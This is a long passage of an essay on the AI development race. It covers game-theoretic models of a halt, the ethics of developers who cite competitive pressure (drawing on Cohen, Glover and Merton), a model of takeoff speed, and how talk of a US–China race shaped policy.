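Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) urged the United States to stay ahead, thinks any treaty would be unstable because a country could too easily break it and reach superintelligence first. Hunter Ash, another critic of a pause, argues that nuclear deterrence offers no model for one. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them and retaliate if attacked, but those who fear AI think building a superintelligence is the same as using it. A country that kept its promise not to build one could not retaliate against a country that had secretly built one and kept control of it.

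*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes both men and replies that how badly the loser fares has no effect on whether the game is a stag hunt. That is correct, because the temptation to break out depends only on how a lone race compares with a joint halt. But Ash's worry does affect how much trust a halt requires. At high risk, a developer has to be 75 percent sure that its rival will halt if it values losing at 20, 80 percent sure if it considers losing as bad as a disaster, and 90 percent sure if it puts losing at −100, which is worse than the disaster. Preferring disaster to losing is not far-fetched, since *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a passage that recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

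The remedy depends on which game the two sides are in. *Against racing to AGI* distinguishes verification, which tells each side whether the other is complying, from enforcement, which penalizes cheating. In an assurance game, good verification may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating even when it knows the other is honest, so someone has to change the payoffs. At moderate risk the gain from cheating is 30, so a penalty that is certain to be applied would have to exceed 30 to deter cheating.

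Inspection can also act as the penalty for cheating. Suppose that whenever inspectors catch a cheat, the rival still has time to start racing again, which leaves the cheat with 42 instead of 80. Cheating then leaves a party worse off than complying, on average, if inspectors catch it more than about 79 percent of the time. A planner can ask engineers whether inspectors could catch cheating that often, which is more useful than asking whether rivals can be trusted in general.

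The assumption that the rival is racing also needs checking. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, because they see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. Public evidence cannot rule out a secret programme, but a planner who assumes that China is racing relies on a claim that specialists dispute.

### More than two players

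A halt requires more trust when more developers are involved. Suppose five developers are in the high-risk game and one racer is enough to spoil a halt for the rest. Each developer then has to be at least 75 percent sure that all four others will stop. If their decisions are independent, it has to be about 93 percent sure of each one. Roussel and colleagues also expect that adding players would leave less room for a moratorium.

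Rendall and colleagues describe a related danger, the "unilateralist's curse". When several actors judge for themselves whether a step is safe, the least cautious one decides for everyone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aimed at artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Most of those projects could not compete with a frontier developer, so the number that would have to agree is much smaller, though it may grow as the technology becomes cheaper.

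Additional players can also help, because safety research spreads. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues think a country that learned to align AI would have the same reason to share its methods. No state gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. A planner who expects no halt can still count on that common interest, which gives even a racing developer a reason to publish its safety research.

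## When the planner adds to the pressure

In the two-developer example, each developer treats its rival's racing as a fact and responds by racing too. Each is right about the other, but its own racing is also what the other is responding to. A developer that takes competitive pressure as a planning constraint is therefore partly describing its own behavior, whereas a government that does so is describing what other people do.

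*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains how a race to the bottom can start. A company that cuts safety spending to move faster worsens its rivals' expected positions in the race, which gives them a reason to cut their own spending. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game of at least five rounds in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind drove them toward unsafe development. Since falling behind requires someone else to be ahead, a leader that complains about reckless followers may have helped cause their recklessness by taking the lead.

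### The kidnapper's argument

G. A. Cohen, in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991), asks what happens to an argument when the person making it also makes one of its premises true. Suppose a kidnapper will return a child only if the parents pay him. A friend of the family might reason that the child should be with its parents, that they can get it back only by paying, and that they should therefore pay. Leaving aside the danger of encouraging other kidnappers, this is a good argument. The kidnapper could make the same argument to the parents, and its premises would be just as true. But he can't use it to justify himself, because he chose to make paying the only way to get the child back, and that choice is vile.

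Cohen's real target was the 1988 tax cut in which the British chancellor, Nigel Lawson, lowered the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 percent. Defenders of such cuts said that talented people would work harder at the lower rate and that the poor would benefit. Cohen does not dispute this. He imagines highly paid managers telling poor people that if the tax goes back up, the managers will work less and the poor will suffer. A poor person could ask why the managers would work less, since they would still be much better off than he is. The managers can't reply that their high pay is necessary to help the poor, because they make it necessary by choosing to work less without it.

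In Cohen's interpersonal test, any member of society can put an argument for a policy to any other member. If the argument relies on a prediction about what some group will do, the listener can ask members of that group to justify doing it. If they have no good answer, the argument fails the test. It may still give other people a reason to adopt the policy, just as the kidnapper's threat gives the parents a reason to pay. The poor can support the lower tax because they expect the managers to do as they say, but the managers "cannot treat their own choices as objective data".

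People often avoid the listener's question by speaking in the third person. Cohen noticed that British academics who wanted higher pay would say "Academics will go abroad" when they themselves were thinking of leaving. The head of an AI company who says "The industry will not slow down" is doing the same. Reifying competition as "the race" makes the question even easier to avoid, because the phrase doesn't name a group that includes the speaker.

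### When a rival says that rivals would race anyway

Unlike the kidnapper, an AI developer doesn't control everything that its argument predicts. Whether it can pass the test depends on which of these two claims it makes:

- "The industry will build superintelligence by 2032."
- "Our rivals will build superintelligence by 2032 even if we stop today."

An independent analyst could offer either claim as a forecast. But if a developer justifies continuing by citing the industry's plans, a member of the public can ask why it is helping to carry them out, and the developer can't answer by citing the industry again. The claim about rivals doesn't raise that question, because it leaves out the developer's own future conduct. The developer must still show that taking part does less harm than standing aside, and it may also have to admit that its earlier releases helped to bring the date so close.

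Cohen considers the objection that no single manager makes the prediction about managers true. He compares each manager to a member of a large band of kidnappers, who could truthfully say that the child would remain a captive if he left, but that wouldn't justify his demand for money. Cohen accepts that such a person may be less responsible than someone who acts alone, but the person still can't say that the result has nothing to do with him.

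Some developers could give better answers. Cohen distinguishes being unable to do something from being unwilling, and he accepts that an overworked surgeon who would be miserable without high pay has a fair claim to it. A company that would go bankrupt during a six-month delay has an answer that a company with years of cash does not. Cohen also accepts that everyone may favour their own interests to a reasonable extent. That could justify taking a rival's customers, but it is hard to see how it could justify exposing people who own no shares in the company to a risk of catastrophe.

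The test also assumes that the speaker owes the listener an answer. British governments in the 1960s and 1970s adjusted their policies to please bankers in Zurich without expecting them to justify themselves to the British public. An American developer may likewise feel that it owes no explanation to a Chinese company. But it can't treat the American public that way while asking for their trust.

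### Planning around one's own failings

Developers predict both their rivals' behaviour and their own. Suppose a company is deciding whether to promise the government that it will halt training if outside testers find a particular danger. It expects that its investors would object to a halt and that it would give in.

Professor Procrastinate, whom Estlund uses to defend planning around wrongdoing, has the same problem. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed him in a 1986 paper. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks the professor to comment on a paper before a job interview. If he agrees and comments on it, the student will get a first-rate job. If he declines, the student will ask somebody else and get a second-rate job. If he agrees but doesn't comment, the student will get no job. The professor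 could agree and comment on the paper, but if he agrees, he won't comment on it.

Actualists say the professor ought to decline, because declining would actually turn out better than agreeing. Possibilists say he ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing he can do. But if he agrees and then doesn't do the job, the student is left with nothing. Actualism, though, seems to let him escape a duty just by being lazy, or even by intending to do the job badly.

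Possibilists reply, much as Estlund does, that the professor's duty to decline is only conditional. Jackson and Pargetter were actualists, but they thought both that he ought to decline and that he ought to agree and then write. He can't do both, but *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their explanation that this doesn't trap him, because if he agreed and wrote, his reason to decline would disappear.

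Suppose a promise that the company keeps is worth 10 to the public, and one that it breaks is worth 0 because the government relied on it. Making no promise is worth 6, because the government then writes its own rules. If the company is certain to give in, it does less harm by making no promise. If it has a 40 percent chance of holding firm, promising is worth 4 on average, which is still less than 6. Promising is better only when the chance is above 60 percent.

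The company could raise its chance of holding firm by saving enough cash to survive a year without new investment, or by appointing directors whom investors can't remove. If these steps raised the chance to 70 percent, promising would be worth 7. Philosophers known as securitists take a middle position that fits this case. They think a prediction about your later conduct affects what you ought to do now only if you can't now control that conduct. On this view, a company that could bind itself today can't use its expected weakness as a reason not to promise.

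Possibilism can also make a planner complacent. The Stanford entry describes Apathetic Andy, who could play video games tonight and give money to charity tomorrow, but will give only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer. Possibilism permits the games because he could still give tomorrow. A company that says "we can always stand up to our investors when the time comes" makes the same mistake if it will give in unless it prepares now.

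Outsiders can act without settling this dispute. Even possibilists accept that a friend who knows the professor should advise him to decline. Similarly, a legislator who expects the company to give in should write a law that doesn't depend on its promise. The company should say that it is withholding the promise because it expects to give in, and describe what it has done to become more reliable. The quarrel over Anthropic's promises is partly about whether to make or withhold such a promise.

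### "If I don't, someone else will"

A developer can also say that its decision makes no difference because another company would take its place. Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (published in Polish in *Etyka* as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else would do it if he refused. Politicians use the same excuse for selling arms, and *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, by Christensen, attributes a version of it to the former British foreign secretary Philip Hammond. Glover points out that a hired killer could use the excuse too, since somebody will always take the job.

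He still takes the excuse seriously, because he thinks people should judge actions by their consequences. He first separates outcomes with a sharp threshold from outcomes that are a matter of degree. A candidate with 1,001 votes beats one with 1,000, and any further votes change nothing. During a power shortage, by contrast, one household's heater might make everyone's blackout last a hundredth of a second longer.

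To show that tiny harms count, Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal a lunch from one of 100 villagers. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's plate. Each plate holds 100 beans, so the villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any one of them. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, a rule he calls the principle of divisibility.

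A developer may be right that superintelligence will be built with or without it, since one other company is enough. But its work could still affect how soon superintelligence arrives and how much safety research people finish first, because these are matters of degree.

Glover also looks for side effects. A scientist who turns down the weapons job can do more useful research, may make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and can campaign against it without seeming a hypocrite. One who takes the job and deliberately works slowly has to keep up a deception that may spread to the rest of his life. Glover pays special attention to spirals, where the number of people doing something affects how many others join in. When a small political party gains votes, for example, other voters start to think it could win. A new AI company may likewise lead investors to think there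 is room for another.

These considerations don't always favour refusing. Glover describes a scientist with a large family, little influence and hardly any chance of other work, and admits that the balance might then favour taking the job.

He also discusses fairness. A person who stops helping to push a car uphill makes the work harder for the others, whereas a person who doesn't vote burdens nobody. A developer that races while others hold back is like the person who stops pushing, because its speed makes it harder for them to hold back. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a course summary of the essay, adds that people who care about fairness may object even when nobody else has to work harder.

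### What one more company adds

To judge the claim that someone else would do it, a reader needs some idea of how much one company adds to the pressure. The economist Li Gan, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), models a future "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. A company that goes slower leaves more time for safety research but is less likely to win a commercial prize.

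When another company joins the race, each company has more reason to hurry. It has one more rival to beat to the prize, and because it accounts for a smaller share of the total danger, it reduces that danger less by slowing down alone.

| Companies racing | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
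| Four or five | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

When a third company enters, takeoff shortens by 9.7 months, or about a third, and the chance of catastrophe rises by 22 percentage points. Gan assumes here that the total danger at a given level of effort doesn't depend on the number of companies, so the whole increase comes from everyone racing harder. A fourth company shortens takeoff by another 3.4 months. A fifth changes nothing, because the others already spend everything on capability except the 5 percent reserved for safety.

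Now suppose the third company thinks there is a 70 percent chance that another company would take its place if it stayed out. By entering, it shortens takeoff by 2.9 months on average (30 percent of 9.7) and adds 6.6 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe (30 percent of 22). Its entry would have no effect only if a replacement were certain to enter and just as fast.

The figures for three companies are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of competition so that three companies would choose to spend half their computing power on capability. In the model, every new company also brings its own computing power, whereas a real one might take chips that its rivals would have used. In another version of the model, each company adds its own danger. Companies may then race less hard as their number grows,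 but the total risk still rises with each added company, up to five companies.

### What defenders can reply

Defenders of a developer can say that the developer controls only its own share of the race, and Gan's results support them. If one of three companies slows to the pace that would be best for all three together, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace, and the risk falls much less than it would under a common rule. If the company slows only slightly, its rivals hardly react. So a developer is right to doubt that its own pause would end the race, but by the principle of divisibility it is still responsible for its share.

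Defenders can also say that a careful newcomer improves the industry's standards. In Gan's model, if all three companies spent 25 percent of their computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent, even though they would race harder. With only two companies, it was 53 percent. The newcomer would therefore have to get the whole industry to spend five times as much of its computing power on safety just to undo the risk it added by entering.

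A voice in policy could be worth more. In the model, a common rule on how much computing power companies use for capability cuts the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent. Suppose such a rule is impossible unless the third company enters and argues for it. If nobody would have taken its place, entering must create at least a 32 percent chance of getting the rule to lower the overall risk (22 ÷ 69). If there was a 70 percent chance that another company would have entered instead and not argued for the rule, about 10 percent is enough (6.6 ÷ 69). A company that makes this defence should say which rule it wants, what it has done to get it and why officials would listen.

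Finally, an executive can give a self-serving reason for a decision that is right on other grounds. Glover discusses Bernard Williams's story of a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. They offer to free nineteen if he shoots one himself. Glover thinks a traveller who refuses in order to keep his hands clean sacrifices other people's lives to do so. He adds that we can admire somebody's character and still think they chose wrongly. Likewise, if an argument fails Cohen's test, a reader should reject it as a justification but still has to judge the decision by its likely results. Unlike the traveller, who did nothing to bring about the shooting, a company that has spent years building frontier models helped to create the choice it now faces.

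### Two questions for a planner who is also a rival

A developer should estimate in its plan how its releases affect its rivals' schedules, explain how it and its investors would profit from continuing to race, and say what it would do if its rivals stopped. For example, a developer might write: "Our last model probably led our closest rival to release its next one two months early. We expect to lose a tenth of our revenue if we delay the next model by six months. We could survive that, but our investors would oppose it." Readers can dispute each of these claims, which they could not do if the plan mentioned only "the competitive environment".

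*Would its reasoning hold if every rival used it?* This resembles the question "What if everyone did that?", which Glover distrusts. If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, the result would be terrible, but a weapons scientist can describe his action more exactly as taking a job that an equally able person would otherwise take. If everyone did only that, no more weapons would exist than before. Glover credits this point to David Lyons, who argued that once the description is complete, asking about everyone gives the same answer as asking about one person. If the description leaves out other people's behaviour, the question might lead a country to disarm alone and be destroyed.

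The question for a plan is whether its reasoning makes its own premise true. This avoids both problems because a developer doesn't have to act as if its rivals would copy it. Suppose both developers in the earlier example write, "We will race because our rival will." When the risk is high, they both race, although both would prefer a joint halt. Each was right about the other only because both reasoned the same way. If both had instead written, "We will halt on 1 March if inspectors confirm that our rival has halted too," they could both have stopped.

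At moderate risk, a developer that signed the same offer would still be tempted to break it. An honest planner would admit this and state how large a penalty would persuade the developer to keep the agreement.

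## Whether talk of a race makes the race worse

A developer can add to the pressure on its rivals through what it publishes as well as through the AI systems it releases. If its plan says that no rival will ever slow down, rivals may read that and conclude that it won't slow down either. Many critics of race talk believe the same thing happens between countries. The claim is hard to show because competition and talk about competition usually grow at the same time.

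### False beliefs that come true

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the idea its name in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He imagined a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails, because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. Predictions about Halley's comet, by contrast, don't affect its orbit.

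Merton's definition is stricter than the everyday use of the phrase. The belief has to be false at the start and has to cause the behaviour that makes it true. If the bank was already insolvent, the rumour was true and doesn't meet the definition. Merton also applied the idea to war. Two countries come to believe that war between them is inevitable, each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and the growing stocks of weapons help to bring the war about. Scholars of international relations call a closely related process the security dilemma. Steps that one state takes to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind, and both end up less safe. Arbel and Tokson argue that the race metaphor creates a security dilemma over AI.

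Not every false alarm ends like the bank run. Suppose two countries each spend $100 billion a year on AI, plus half of whatever they expect the other to spend. If both forecast correctly, each spends $200 billion. Then the first country receives a false report that the second is about to spend $400 billion. The table shows what happens next in two versions of this example. In the second, each country also starts a crash programme, costing another $200 billion a year, whenever it expects the other to spend more than $300 billion.

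| Step | Gradual response only | With crash programmes |
|---|---|---|
| First country acts on the false report | $300 billion | $500 billion |
| Second country responds | $250 billion | $550 billion |
| First country responds | $225 billion | $575 billion |
| Where spending settles | $200 billion each | $600 billion each |

If countries respond only gradually, the report raises spending for a while and then its effect fades, because each country matches only half of any increase by the other. If they also launch crash programmes, spending stays at $600 billion long after everyone has forgotten the report, and each government can truthfully say that it is only keeping up with the other. So a critic has to show both that race talk makes people hurry and that some reaction to it is strong enough to keep itself going.

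The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a real but messy example of talk of a race making the race worse. Many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged them by boasting that his factories turned out rockets like sausages. By late 1961 American officials knew from satellite photographs that the Soviet Union had very few. The United States still deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union later built a large force of its own. The false belief helped to start the American build-up. It is harder to say how much it contributed to the Soviet one, because backing down in the Cuban missile crisis had given Soviet leaders a separate reason to want more missiles.

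Merton thought people could break such cycles by changing institutions. Once the US government insured bank deposits, depositors who heard a rumour had little to gain by withdrawing their money, and bank failures became rare. Inspection could do something similar for AI, because a developer that can check whether its rival is training a new model doesn't have to act on rumours.

### Rivalry as something states do

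Merton's bank was sound until the rumour started, but two states may already have good reasons to fear each other before anyone talks of a race. Many international relations scholars have thought that all states do. They argued that because no government stands above states to protect them, a condition they call anarchy, each state has to arm itself, and its neighbours have to arm in response.

Alexander Wendt answered them in *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992). He pointed out that British missiles did not mean the same thing to the United States as Soviet ones, although no world government protected it from either. In his view, states learn whom to fear from how they treat one another. He imagined two parties meeting for the first time. One makes a gesture, the other decides whether it is hostile and responds, and the first then has to interpret the response. After enough exchanges,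 each has a settled view of the other, and of itself as the other's rival or partner. A rivalry formed this way is real, but it depends on both parties continuing to act as rivals.

Wendt thought that ending a rivalry took more than kinder words. He accepted that one aggressive state can force peaceful neighbours to arm, and that an established rivalry keeps giving both sides evidence for distrust. His example of a way out was Mikhail Gorbachev, whose painful one-sided concessions in the 1980s made it harder for Western governments to keep treating the Soviet Union as an enemy. Dale Copeland, a critic of Wendt, objected that a government cannot know what another will want in ten years, so even friendly states have reason to be careful.

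Both arguments apply to AI. American officials would probably worry much less about a powerful French model than about an equally powerful Chinese one, so capability alone doesn't explain the rivalry. That doesn't mean the worry about China is mistaken. But a strategist who treats China as a rival should be able to say what conduct justifies that view and what conduct would count against it.

### Using a model and making it true

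The sociologist Donald MacKenzie drew a more exact distinction in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), his study of financial economics. People can use a model without it making any difference, as when a trader quotes a formula to defend a price he would have charged anyway. Using a model can also change what people do. In a few cases, using it makes the world more like the model, which MacKenzie calls "Barnesian performativity", after the sociologist Barry Barnes. He also allows that using a model can make it less accurate.

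MacKenzie's main case is the formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973 for pricing options, which are contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell a share later at a price fixed now. An options exchange opened in Chicago that year, and its early prices often differed noticeably from the formula. Black sold sheets of calculated prices, which traders carried on the trading floor. They bought options priced below the formula's value and sold those priced above it, which pushed prices towards the formula. After the stock market crash of October 1987, prices moved away from the formula again. MacKenzie suggests that portfolio insurance, a selling strategy based on the same theory, may have made the crash worse.

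He could make this argument because he had prices from before and after traders adopted the formula. But trading became cheaper and easier in the same years, which would also have brought prices closer to the theory.

Suppose a strategist shows her directors a slide that describes their market as a race. The description has an effect if they shorten safety testing because of it, but not if they had already decided to and merely cite it. Even if it does affect them, it makes the market more of a race only if rivals respond by shortening their own tests. It could also help to end the race, if the slide leaks and an alarmed legislature limits the training of new models. Critics often have evidence that people in Washington use race talk, and some evidence that it affects them. To show that it makes the race worse, they also need evidence of how rivals behaved before and after.

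### One game with two names

Psychologists can compare how people act in the same situation under different names, which historians can't do. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, had people play a prisoner's dilemma for several rounds. The rules and payoffs were the same for everyone, but half the players heard it called the "Wall Street Game" and half the "Community Game". Among Stanford undergraduates, about two-thirds cooperated in the first round of the Community Game and about one-third in the first round of the Wall Street Game. The gap was similar among Israeli pilots, who played in Hebrew under equivalent names. Cooperation later fell under both names as players retaliated against one another, but it stayed higher in the Community Game.

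Liberman and her colleagues also asked people who knew the players well, such as the pilots' instructors, to predict who would cooperate. Their predictions were useless. When asked to allow for the game's name, they changed their estimates by only 15 to 20 percentage points, about half the real difference. An executive who is certain that a rival is ruthless by nature may also be giving too much weight to character and too little to how the situation is described.

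A game's name might make people want to cooperate, or it might make them expect cooperation from others. Tore Ellingsen and three colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Social Framing Effects: Preferences or Beliefs?* (2012). They too found more cooperation in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game", but the difference disappeared when only one of the two players controlled her own move, and also when the players moved one after the other. If the community name had made people kinder, it should have worked in those versions too. Ellingsen and his colleagues concluded that the name works mainly by changing what each player expects from the other.

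Anna Dreber and colleagues (2013) tested whether a game's name affects behaviour in the dictator game, in which one person divides some money and the other has no say. The name made no difference. This supports the view that a name affects behaviour by changing what players expect others to do, because the person dividing the money didn't need to predict anyone's behaviour.

In a prisoner's dilemma, though, defecting earns more money whatever the other player does, so expectations shouldn't affect someone who cares only about money. Expectations matter because many people want to cooperate if their partner does. For them the game is closer to the assurance game of the high-risk developers, each of whom halts only if it is more than 75 percent sure that its rival will. A label that cut such a developer's confidence from 80 to 60 percent would make it race. The label would make no difference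 to a developer in a true prisoner's dilemma, which would race at any level of confidence.

### Does studying self-interest make people selfish?

If a name can change behaviour in an afternoon, years of studying rational self-interest might change it more. Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan reported in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993) that economics students defected in a prisoner's dilemma about 60 percent of the time, and other students about 39 percent. But the gap might exist only because selfish people are more likely to choose economics.

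Later studies mostly point that way. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier (2003) used records from the University of Zurich, which asks students every semester whether they will give to two funds for students in need. Where students of economic subjects gave less, the gap already existed when they began their studies. Girardi and colleagues (2021) followed students through four microeconomics courses at an American university and found no clear effect on their selfishness, or on how selfish they thought other people were. Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996) left stamped envelopes containing $10 in university classrooms. Students in economics classes posted 56 percent of them, and students in other classes posted 31 percent.

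Philipp Gerlach (2017) found that economics students largely agreed with other students about what counts as a fair offer but expected to receive worse offers than those students did. This expectation helped explain why they offered less themselves.

A two-word name has a large effect and a whole course has almost none, possibly because both players hear the name and each knows that the other has heard it. The name can therefore change what they expect of each other, whereas a course reaches only the student who takes it. If that is right, a description of AI competition will have the most effect when it is public and each side knows that the other has taken it in.

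### From students to companies and states

The players in these experiments knew almost nothing about their partners, so the name was one of the few clues they had. An AI company has seen its rivals' past releases, tracks their prices and talks to customers who use their models, so a word like "race" should influence it less. The players also had little money at stake, whereas directors who misjudge a rival can lose their company, so they have a strong reason to check.

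Governments are closer to the players in one respect, because neither Washington nor Beijing can easily see what the other's most secret projects are doing, and labels can have more influence when each side has to guess. Groups may also react differently from individuals. Tim Wildschut and colleagues (2003) combined the results of many experiments and found that groups compete more than individuals do in games like the prisoner's dilemma, partly because they trust each other less.

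The experiments are therefore good evidence that a shared description can change behaviour by changing expectations, but poor evidence of how large the change would be in AI. They don't justify expecting the US and Chinese governments to cooperate twice as much if officials stopped saying "race".

### How the US–China story spread

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) gave an early warning about the race narrative in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They treated its dangers separately from those of an actual race, and suggested that people describe AI development in ways that encourage collaboration. They thought the narrative had some basis, because companies were competing for a small number of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead.

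In 2017, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The same year, Vladimir Putin said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world". CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) reports that more than a dozen governments had announced AI programmes within two years, and argues that the arms-race story was wrong about the risks and created new ones.

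Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* follows the story in American politics. The article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so it isn't independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's views. It also discloses that Transformer's main funder paid for some of the research groups that shaped the Biden administration's China policy. The events it describes are mostly public, and they show people citing the race as a reason for very different demands.

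| Year | Who invoked China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, speaking to US intelligence officials | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate | No restrictions that would hold back work such as facial recognition |
| 2021 | A national commission on AI chaired by Eric Schmidt | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
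| 2024 | A website funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz | Defeat of SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests |
| 2025 | OpenAI, commenting on the planned AI Action Plan | Faster building of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |

Altman told the officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one of them later concluded that Altman was making a sales pitch. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, described an open secret in Washington to Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". But some of the speakers were surely sincere. Dario Amodei and Altman had written about the dangers of falling behind before they had much to sell, and Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, reads these early writings as evidence of conviction.

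People who agree that the United States is in a race can still disagree about what counts as winning and what the country should do. Anthropic cited the competition to argue for tighter limits on selling chips to China. Nvidia, which makes the chips, replied that America wins by selling them. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, which makes chip exports a way of winning.

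### What the talk did to regulation

Race talk has most clearly affected American regulation, but the effects are smaller than critics sometimes imply. President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order on his first day back in office, and Sacks defended the decision by citing competition from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the ban's supporters warned that the United States would lose the AI arms race without it. Arbel and Tokson quote the line "we can't let China get the upper hand" from advertisements for the ban.

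The Senate then removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, did veto SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. He may have had other reasons too. The companies that warned about China also had lobbyists and money, including more than $100 million raised by a single political fund in which OpenAI's president was involved. Any estimate of how much their warnings mattered has to allow for what the money would have achieved anyway.

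### Has the prophecy come true?

Ó hÉigeartaigh made the strongest case against the race story in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He denies that China is locked in a race with the United States to build superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance, though not that the two countries compete over AI. Rendall and colleagues quote him calling the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reproduces a passage in which he accepts that the technology might one day let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

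Chinese policy gives him some support. According to Transformer, China's main national strategy for AI doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI) and focuses on getting industries to use AI. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore" ways of developing AGI. It had made no concerted attempt to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build superintelligence would need. Several Chinese chief executives say they are pursuing AGI, but with far less money. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

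This evidence is a problem for anyone who also thinks that race talk fulfils itself. By March 2026, American politicians and executives had been talking about a race for almost nine years. If the Chinese government still wasn't racing to superintelligence, the talk had not yet produced the race it described. Critics can reply that it still might, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. The warning is reasonable, but it is a forecast. Critics can also say that race talk has already fulfilled itself inside the United States, where companies race one another and cite China as the reason. But those companies would have had plenty of reasons to compete anyway.

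One small piece of evidence that talk of a race has an effect in China comes from a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025. The AI Action Plan had just come out, and Samm Sacks recalls a Chinese participant saying that the plan's talk of a race for dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If many Chinese officials reacted as the participant described, the plan weakened the people most likely to support a joint slowdown. But this is one person's remark, passed on by an American who dislikes the race story.

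Werner describes a larger feedback loop, in which talk of a contest that only one side can win makes China feel it has to catch up, and China's efforts then seem to justify the talk. Her examples include Chinese limits on exports of gallium and germanium, two materials used in making chips, and a $47.5 billion fund for the Chinese chip industry. But China was responding to US actions, above all restrictions on chip sales, and those restrictions were enough to show Chinese officials that they had a rival. Race talk may still have affected China indirectly, by helping to win support for the restrictions in Washington. Werner thinks other factors, such as money, hardware and published research, matter far more to whether China catches up.

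A collection of essays from Cambridge University claims more than this evidence supports. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* summarises the collection as saying that the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. But we can't tell whether the framing fulfilled itself without first asking whether it was already accurate. If China had been racing all along, the speakers in Washington would have been describing an existing race, like people who correctly reported that a bank was insolvent.

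### What would remain without the word

Some of the competition doesn't depend on what anyone calls it. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire argues that the hardware contest depends on how many chips each country can make and how good they are, because together these determine its total computing power. Changing the vocabulary would not by itself improve either. A writer for the Lowy Institute observes that Chinese developers follow American ones closely and have customers abroad, including American technology companies. If politicians stopped saying "race", those customers would still compare the two countries' models on price and quality.

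McGuire notes that the United States and China have separate chip industries partly because of regulations. Officials wrote those regulations in the belief that the two countries were in a contest. China's shortage of advanced chips is now well established, and it exists partly because people acted on that description. A strategist still has to plan around the shortage.

Talk of a race can also help end one. Merton called a prediction that prevents its own fulfilment a suicidal prophecy. In an earlier essay he gave the example of Marx's prediction that workers would grow steadily poorer. Socialists spread the prediction, workers organised, and their collective bargaining slowed the process. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* similarly argues that the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union heightened tensions but eventually led to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

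The employees who signed the July 2026 statement described intense competitive pressure because they wanted governments to act on it, and chief executives used their essays later that year for a similar purpose. They could hardly have asked for help with the race without mentioning it. A strategist who avoids mentioning competitive pressure for fear of making it worse also gives up the chance to persuade anyone to reduce it.

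### Who hears it, and what would they do?

A reader can judge a description of the race by asking who hears it and what they would do differently if they believed it. The answers can differ greatly between equally accurate descriptions.

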